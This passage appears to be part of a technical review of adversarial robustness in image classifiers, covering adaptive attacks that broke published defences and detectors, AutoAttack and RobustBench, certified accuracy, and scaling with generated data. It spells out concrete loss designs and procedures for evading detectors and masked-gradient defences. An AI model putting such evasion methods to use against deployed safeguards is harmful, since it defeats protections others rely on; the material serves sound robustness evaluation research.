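Some of these networks were still fairly robust, but only because they included adversarial training. The network inside mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the blending, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net reduced robustness, since adversarial training alone gave the same network design more than 40%. As with thermometer encoding in 2018, the attack used in training had probably handled the extra component badly.

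Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. They found that designers often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an older one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence.

### Building a loss that matches the defence

For each defence, Tramèr et al. read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack had failed, and wrote a loss for gradient descent to optimize. They kept the loss as simple as possible, because failures are easier to diagnose with fewer parts. They also wanted it to be consistent, so that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success.

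Asymmetrical adversarial training shows what goes wrong otherwise. It has one detector per class, and the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i$ is the answer. If the highest score is too low, the defence rejects the image. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$L(x') = \max_{i\ne y} h_i(x') .$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, a change that raises both by 4 increases this loss from 3 to 7 without changing the predicted class. Even a perfect optimizer could therefore fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and first maximized its lead, $h_t(x') - \max_{i\ne t} h_i(x')$. Once $t$ was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence would accept the image. They repeated this for every wrong class, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defence to hold because its designers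 seemed to have done everything right.

The k-winners-take-all defence blocks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps a fixed share of the largest values, 10% in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. The gradient describes the slope of the current plateau but not the jumps, so it doesn't show whether the loss rises or falls overall. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial examples only by luck.

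Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps using this estimate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. For their black-box test, the designers had relied on transfer attacks, which often fail when the substitute differs from the target, even if both have the same design.

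Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class in logits, and rejects the image if noise reduces a lead too much. Two standard attacks fail this test for opposite reasons:

- PGD makes the network extremely confident. If noise cuts a lead of 40 to 15, the drop of 25 stands out against a drop of perhaps 2 for a natural image.
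- The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary. Its lead may be only 0.5, but noise easily pushes the image back across the boundary and turns the lead into −9.

A successful adversarial example needs ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a small change that gave the altered image the same logits $z$:

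$$\text{minimise } \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also matched the logits of noisy copies, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some natural images. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Their own attack also averaged over noise, but it kept a loss that produced overconfident examples.

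Sometimes the designers had stopped their attacks too early. Their PGD attack on the ensemble-diversity defence took ten steps and left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and then to 0% after a few repeats.

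### A break in two and a half hours

Later that year, Carlini (2020) recorded his screen while he attacked another new detector, in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. He broke the defence two and a half hours after opening the code, and wrote that the thirteen earlier attacks had taken a similar amount of time.

The honeypot defence deliberately trains the network to misclassify any image in a predictable way when a particular pattern is added. The designers expected attacks to exploit this weakness, producing adversarial examples with internal activations similar to those of images with the pattern. A detector rejects any image whose activations are too similar to those the pattern produces.

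The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random natural image, so guessing gives 0.5. Carlini first reduced the AUC to 0.46 by minimizing a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and he could not explain why their results differed.

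Optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals can waste the budget on making an image more misclassified when it only needs to become less suspicious. Carlini therefore switched between the goals. When the classifier was wrong, each step reduced the detector's score. When the classifier was right, each step raised the classifier's loss, but without the part that would have undone progress against the detector. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, so adversarial examples nearly always scored as less suspicious than natural images. An attacker who does not know the signature can estimate it by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples.

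The break was partial because the designers then added randomness and more layers to the defence. Carlini did not test the new version.

### AutoAttack

How well a hand-designed attack works depends on its designer's skill. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needs no tuning. They blamed many misleading results on PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

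With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer adds little. A large step explores the allowed set but cannot settle on a maximum, while a small one can get stuck near its starting point. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves it when progress slows. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. Progress counts as slow if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the last check. After each halving, Auto-PGD continues from the best point so far.

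Cross-entropy can lose its gradient when the logits are large, as it did with defensive distillation. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two have 7 and 5, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. With logits of 900, 700 and 500, it is still −0.5. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and give the attack no direction.

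The choice of loss affected robust accuracy more than the step size did. Over the 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average robust accuracy against attacks using the cross-entropy loss was 54.8% with the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.0% with Auto-PGD. Changing the loss to DLR reduced the average to 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong answer.
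- **Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss** tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, one at a time.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, by treating the boundary as locally flat.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it.

An image counts as safe only if it survives all four attacks. Using all four matters because each sometimes fails badly. One CIFAR-10 model still had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0% with DLR loss. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. It always brought accuracy to within 12 percentage points of the lowest value any of the attacks reached.

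Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original papers for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table compares some familiar defences on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
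|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Free adversarial training | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 53.4% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% |

The plain forms of adversarial training lost three to five points, while the two defences that interfered with gradients lost more than 26. Another method, which had seemed much better than Mądry's network, fell from 66.9% to 26.9% and turned out to be much worse.

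### RobustBench's entry rules

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, which Bunzel describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. To make a fixed attack reliable, Croce and colleagues restricted the models they accept. A model must:

- have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes models that round their inputs;
- give the same output every time, which excludes random resizing, ME-Net and randomized smoothing;
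- run without an optimization loop, which excludes defences such as Defense-GAN that search for a cleaned image.

These rules exclude the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them when reliable standard tests exist. Until then, the success of adversarial training on RobustBench provides little evidence about the excluded defences.

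Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained model so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. The maintainers mark results without a shared model as unverified. If a hand-made attack does better than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows its result too.

A misleading defence can still satisfy all three rules. The k-winners-take-all network did, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of masked gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this further drop exceeds 0.2 points. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

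### Can an automatic attack be enough?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can test every defence, because for any fixed attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two of those four, which they broke completely. It also cannot directly test detectors, which made up several of the thirteen.

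Hand-made attacks are not always stronger than AutoAttack, though. AutoAttack reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, although the two groups may have tested different trained versions. Croce and Hein also recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences, which is a more modest claim than the one their critics rejected. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks as well.

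AutoAttack seems quite accurate for adversarially trained networks without unusual components. Adding another strong attack lowered the scores of the three leading CIFAR-10 entries of 2021 by at most 0.06 points. This result is much weaker evidence that AutoAttack is accurate for a new kind of defence, because the designer may have found an obstacle that AutoAttack cannot handle. A designer can also tune a method until AutoAttack fails, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

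Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of the expert's work. They collected building blocks from earlier attacks, including attack algorithms, losses and ways to bypass parts of a network. Given a new defence, their program does the following:

1. It looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or by using BPDA to approximate their gradients.
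2. It tries many combinations of attacks, settings and losses on a few images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.
3. It adds the best attack to a list, sets aside the images that this attack fools, and searches for another attack on the rest.

The program always checks its examples on the original defended network. Of the 24 defended models tested, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or slightly better on the others. This contradicts the strict claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, the program can only combine known techniques, and Yao and colleagues considered automating the invention of new attacks out of reach. Later researchers gave that task to language models.

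A different approach is to test the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built a modified network with known adversarial examples and checked whether the designers' attack could find them. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random altered images well inside the budget, and others exactly at its limit.
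2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner images in one class and those at the limit in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the original image. Since every image at the limit is now an adversarial example, a sound attack should succeed.
5. Try a similar number of random changes, to check that the task is not too easy.

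If a defence uses a detector, the planted examples must also go undetected. A second version of the test reverses the detector's decision, so an attack that ignores the detector cannot pass both versions.

The original attacks failed the test for eleven of thirteen published defences, a different set from the thirteen of 2020. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two. An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but passing does not prove the claim, because the new last layer may be easier to attack than the original network.

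Some critics want to reduce the dependence on attacks. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack and norm, and that it is slow to measure. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 images for one large ImageNet model. The alternative they propose computes one input gradient per image and measures how well its edges match those of the image, because robust networks' gradients tend to follow visible edges. Scoring 14 models on ten images each took 18.2 seconds.

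Across 38 models, including some that answer questions about images, the score agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The score could help choose which models to test first. But Wang and colleagues judged it against PGD and AutoAttack rankings, so the agreement cannot show that it measures robustness better than attacks do. They also have no general theory linking the score to robustness, and the score does not estimate how many images an attacker can change.

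### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget, doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks are. On MNIST, it can be close to the accuracy measured under attack. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests came from training designed for certification. At a budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, which are 0.64 points apart.

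The gap is much larger on photographs. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, using a network design that limits how fast its outputs can change, with a clean accuracy of about 55%. Rice's early-stopped network has an accuracy of 53.4% under AutoAttack and 85.3% on clean images, but no comparable proof.

Part of the gap comes from loose bounds in the proofs. Suppose an input $x$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and two units in a network both compute $x$. Their difference is always zero, but a proof that tracks only the interval for each unit treats them as independent and gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer. Certified training trains networks to keep their intervals narrow, but this restricts what they can learn and lowers clean accuracy.

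Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the classifier gives this answer on at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since $p$ has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

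With $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying an L2 budget of 0.5 requires the same answer on 84% of noisy copies. That is hard because the noise typically changes each pixel value by more than 100 of its 255 steps. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a generative model to remove the noise before classification and certified about 65% of CIFAR-10 images at this budget. Rice's L2-trained network kept 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is small here, although the smoothed classifier benefited from extra training images.

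The method is much less suited to L∞ budgets, because a budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. To certify robustness to changes of that length with the same noise, the classifier would have to assign the same class to about 99.97% of noisy copies.

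## 2019–2026: More data, larger models and where the gains run out

In 2020, PGD training with early stopping gave 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best networks now reach about 75%. Much of the improvement came from millions of extra training images, and some came from larger networks and longer training.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

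Schmidt's theory suggested that a robust classifier needs more examples than one that is only accurate. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues picked 500,000 photographs resembling the CIFAR-10 classes from a large web collection and labelled them with an ordinary classifier instead of by hand. They then ran adversarial training on these and the original images together, and their network reached about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used similar extra photographs and also tuned the rest of the method, including the network's size, its activation functions and weight averaging. They reached about 66% with the extra photographs and about 57% without them.

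In 2021, teams led by Rebuffi and by Gowal replaced the photographs with images from generative models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Later researchers mostly used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with a better diffusion model and 50 million generated images.

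The table shows CIFAR-10 results that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) collected in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. All four networks are WideResNets, the wide convolutional design common in this field.

| Layers | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | none | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 28 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 28 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
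| 70 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Network size and training time also differ between the rows, so the extra images do not explain the whole increase. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They varied the share of generated images used to train one vision transformer design, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate. Trained only on real images, it had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.2% clean accuracy. With 90% generated images, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. With only generated images, they were 73.6% and 94.4%.

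This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of generated images, because Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. They trained the network without generated images on the same 50,000 real images for 1,000 epochs, which is long enough for severe robust overfitting.

### Why generated images help

A generator trained on 50,000 images cannot add information about the world that those images lack. In Schmidt's Gaussian task, generated examples would be useless. If a generator estimated the centre of a class by averaging the training examples, then drew a million new examples around that estimate, averaging those would only give back the same estimate with a little extra noise.

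Generated images can help in practice because adversarial training uses its data inefficiently. Work on robust overfitting showed that a network trained on the same images hundreds of times memorizes them. With 50 million generated images and the usual 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, the network is trained on each generated image only about twice. The generator also produces plausible images that fill the gaps between the training images, and the classifier can learn from these.

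Huang and colleagues found some evidence that the generator's knowledge of images matters. They added a term to adversarial training that rewards a classifier when its internal features for an altered image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise added:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x)\big).$$

Here $h(x')$ and $h_{\text{diff}}(x)$ are the two sets of features, $g$ is a small network that translates between them, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 67.9%. The smaller gain suggests that generated images already provide part of the same knowledge, although the two networks also differ in design.

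They then replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones. With one million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without any such term. The network therefore seems to learn features from generating images that it does not learn from classifying them.

It is less clear how much the quality of the generated images matters. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main reason the images help, and cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. A network trained on generated images needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained without them needed 14. In experiments that varied image quality directly, however, it had a clear effect.

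### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. With few exceptions, they used each image only once per network.

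They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's activations on generated and real images. Lower values are better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65 across the seven settings.

From a series of more than 200 training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss on test images under attack. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $q$ the FID, it can be written as

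$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. The third remains however large the network and the dataset become, but better images reduce it. Because of the negative exponent in the second term, extra images reduce the loss less when their quality is poor.

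The loss $L$ is the TRADES objective, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to accuracy under 40-step PGD with a second fit:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L .$$

For the largest network in these runs, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Their total of 0.73 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 71%. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images, the first two terms shrink to about 0.04 and 0.06, which raises the predicted accuracy to 76%. This gain of five points would take a hundred times as much computation. Most of the remaining loss is in the third term, which neither change affects.

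The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate. The 2023 record holder had 267 million parameters, too many for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the record holder.

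Bartoldson and colleagues then used these findings to train a 94-layer network with 366 million parameters. During training it processed 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original training set. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, partly because the ten attack steps and the TRADES loss make each update require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

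### The predicted plateau

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only the constant 0.48 remains, and the predicted robust accuracy is about 90%. If the FID instead stays at 1.65, the best value in the experiments, the same formulas give a limit of about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with perfect images. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Scaling up this training method is therefore not a practical way to reach human performance.

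The 90% figure is much less certain than the conclusion about compute. It comes from extrapolating the formula far beyond the largest training run and to an image quality that no generator had reached. A second formula also fits the data well, but its constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which gives a limit of about 87% by the same conversion. Both formulas describe only WideResNets trained with one method, so a different design could have a higher limit.

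### Attacked images that mislead people

No network could reach 100% accuracy if some attacks within the budget changed what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified each altered image and stated their confidence. The three people then classified the original versions.

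On average, people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly under attack, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from the average human error of just under 10%. A direct count found a smaller share, with 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. An image counted as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog in an altered picture of a horse. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's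 robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what people see in a small picture, contrary to the assumption behind the benchmark. Its percentages are much less reliable because they come from only three colleagues, who also misclassified roughly a tenth of the original images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The altered images also came from an attack on one unusually robust network. Gaziv and colleagues had found that changes computed on robust networks mislead people more than those computed on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images would probably be smaller for a weaker network.

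Removing the invalid images from the test may also make a network look more robust than it is, because another attack within the budget could have fooled the network with a valid version of the same photograph. For example, an attack can make a horse look like a dog even though a smaller change, which people would not notice, would also have worked.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. It adds a component from *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, to the 94-layer network that had reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

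A network's layers are divided into channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. *MeanSparse* calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel's values over the training set. Before each activation function, it then replaces any value $a$ close to the mean:

$$a \;\to\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

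If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the image, so replacing them with the mean removes one way to attack the network and barely reduces accuracy.

The blocked range also has a gradient of zero, like the rounding defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. The protection may still be real, because a change that stays within the range has no effect on later layers. However, an attacker can push a value just past the edge, where it jumps, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but an attack designed for this component might still remove the 1.6-point gain. BPDA, which broke the rounding defences, would be a suitable test.

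Wu and colleagues came within 0.3 points of the record without such a component. Their larger vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs, compared with 72.17% after 2,000. Its final clean accuracy was 95.76%, about two points higher than the record holder's. Tripling the training of a smaller version raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%, a bigger gain than from using the larger design. This agrees with the finding that earlier networks had trained on too few images for their size. The best design may also change with more training, since transformers had previously done worse than WideResNets on small datasets.

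Huang and colleagues' 2026 method improved the smaller transformer from 71.31% to 72.03%, still below the record. Bunzel's comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, which may reflect fewer submissions to the leaderboard as well as slower progress. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues reached only 44.07%.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is half as large, designers have had more real images and larger networks to work with. The table shows results from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) for four adversarially trained models on a random sample of 1,000 test images.

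| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers, while the other two are convolutional networks. Since ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost the same size and differ by only two points on this small sample, the table does not show that transformers are inherently more robust.

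Much larger training runs have raised robust accuracy further. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion captioned images. To save computation, they started with small images and weak attacks and used full-size images and stronger attacks only at the end. The model reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, roughly 11 points above the previous record. The network and the dataset were both much larger than before, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

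Generated images help here too. Huang and colleagues took networks pretrained on a very large image collection and trained them adversarially on ImageNet. Adding four million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for a medium-sized ConvNeXt and from 51.6% to 54.9% for ViT-B/16. Their feature-matching term raised these figures to 56.4% and 55.5%.

### Scale without adversarial training

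If more data and larger networks improve adversarial training, they might also make ordinary models robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, nearly all without adversarial training. The tests included random colour changes, geometric masks laid over the image, common corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects.

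The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they found

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} N ,$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters. Ten times as much data then lowers the success rate by less than half a point, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 12.5 points. The choice of images seems to matter as well. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many.

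None of these tests used gradients to search for the worst change, so they measure tolerance of unusual images, not robustness to a capable attacker. Images made with plain PGD still fooled large commercial models in 2026, so scale has not replaced adversarial training.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric masks. The model became robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours, so its protection was limited in the same way as that from training against a single norm.

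### Do robust models see categories as people do?

When a large change to an image causes a robust network to misclassify it, the altered image often looks like the wrong class to people too. This suggests that adversarial training makes networks classify images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested that idea by looking for images to which two robust ImageNet models assign different labels, and asking people which label was right.

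For each pair of models, they chose two classes, $A$ and $B$, such as a lion and a race car. They then searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture $x$ that minimizes

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign. A low value means that the first model is confident that the picture shows $A$ and the second that it shows $B$. The search did not use gradients, so masked gradients could not affect it. Sixty people saw a selection of the 1,008 resulting pictures and chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each picture.

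The four models in the ImageNet table matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make them disagree with another model. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time, so most of the pictures were not ambiguous. The average across the models had to be about 50%, because when two models disagree, a person's choice must match exactly one of them. However, no model did clearly better than the others. A model with human-like categories would have matched people about 86% of the time, and the other models would have scored well below 50%.

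A second comparison avoids this problem by using 17 other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people, but 17 models may be too few to detect a weak relationship.

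The pictures were chosen because robust models disagreed about them, so these results do not describe ordinary photographs. The results are also compatible with the altered CIFAR-10 images that misled both people and a robust network. Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer within a small distance of real training images. Further away, the training objective does not determine the boundaries between categories, and networks with similar robust accuracy can have them in very different places.

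## 2019–2026: Carrying robustness over to new tasks and models

Designers usually take an image network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and train it a little more on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. If the original network is robust, the new one might keep that robustness or learn the new task more accurately. Designers could also use the original as a teacher for a network of a different design. Each possibility needs a separate test, because a network can learn a new task very well and still lose all its robustness.

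### Keeping robustness through fine-tuning

The most direct approach is to continue adversarial training on the new task. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network adversarially on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then on CIFAR images for five epochs. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from scratch. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point, so the gain did not depend on extra pictures of the same objects.

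Part of the gain probably came from avoiding robust overfitting, which researchers had not yet described. The networks trained from scratch classified all their training images correctly under attack, a sign of heavy memorization, and five epochs leave little time to memorize. Rice and colleagues later nearly matched the CIFAR-10 figure using only PGD training with early stopping, although they tested against an attack with only ten steps.

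Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, asked whether a network can stay robust on a new task without adversarial training on that task. They first retrained parts of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Retraining only the last layers left its robust accuracy intact, but the accuracy dropped suddenly when they included more layers. The robustness therefore lay mostly in the earlier layers, which compute image features, rather than in the last layer, which turns those features into class scores.

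They then froze the feature layers and trained only a new last layer on unaltered images from another dataset. The table gives the results under 20-step PGD.

| Source and new dataset | Budget | Training of the source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial | 72.1% | 17.7% |
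| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | Adversarial | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | Ordinary | 72.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | Adversarial | 68.9% | 15.2% |

The robust ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of about 27% on its own task, so the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of that robustness. Adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave the same architecture a robust accuracy of 53.1%, more than twice that of the classifier. Frozen features gave the best average of clean and robust accuracy when the new task had few images per class. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust but took about three times as long.

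In one of these experiments, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the single new layer with several, on top of features from an ordinary network. With five hidden layers, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 seemed to rise from 0% to 6.6% under PGD, but it was 0% under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, so the extra layers had only masked the gradient. Networks with robust features stayed robust under both attacks.

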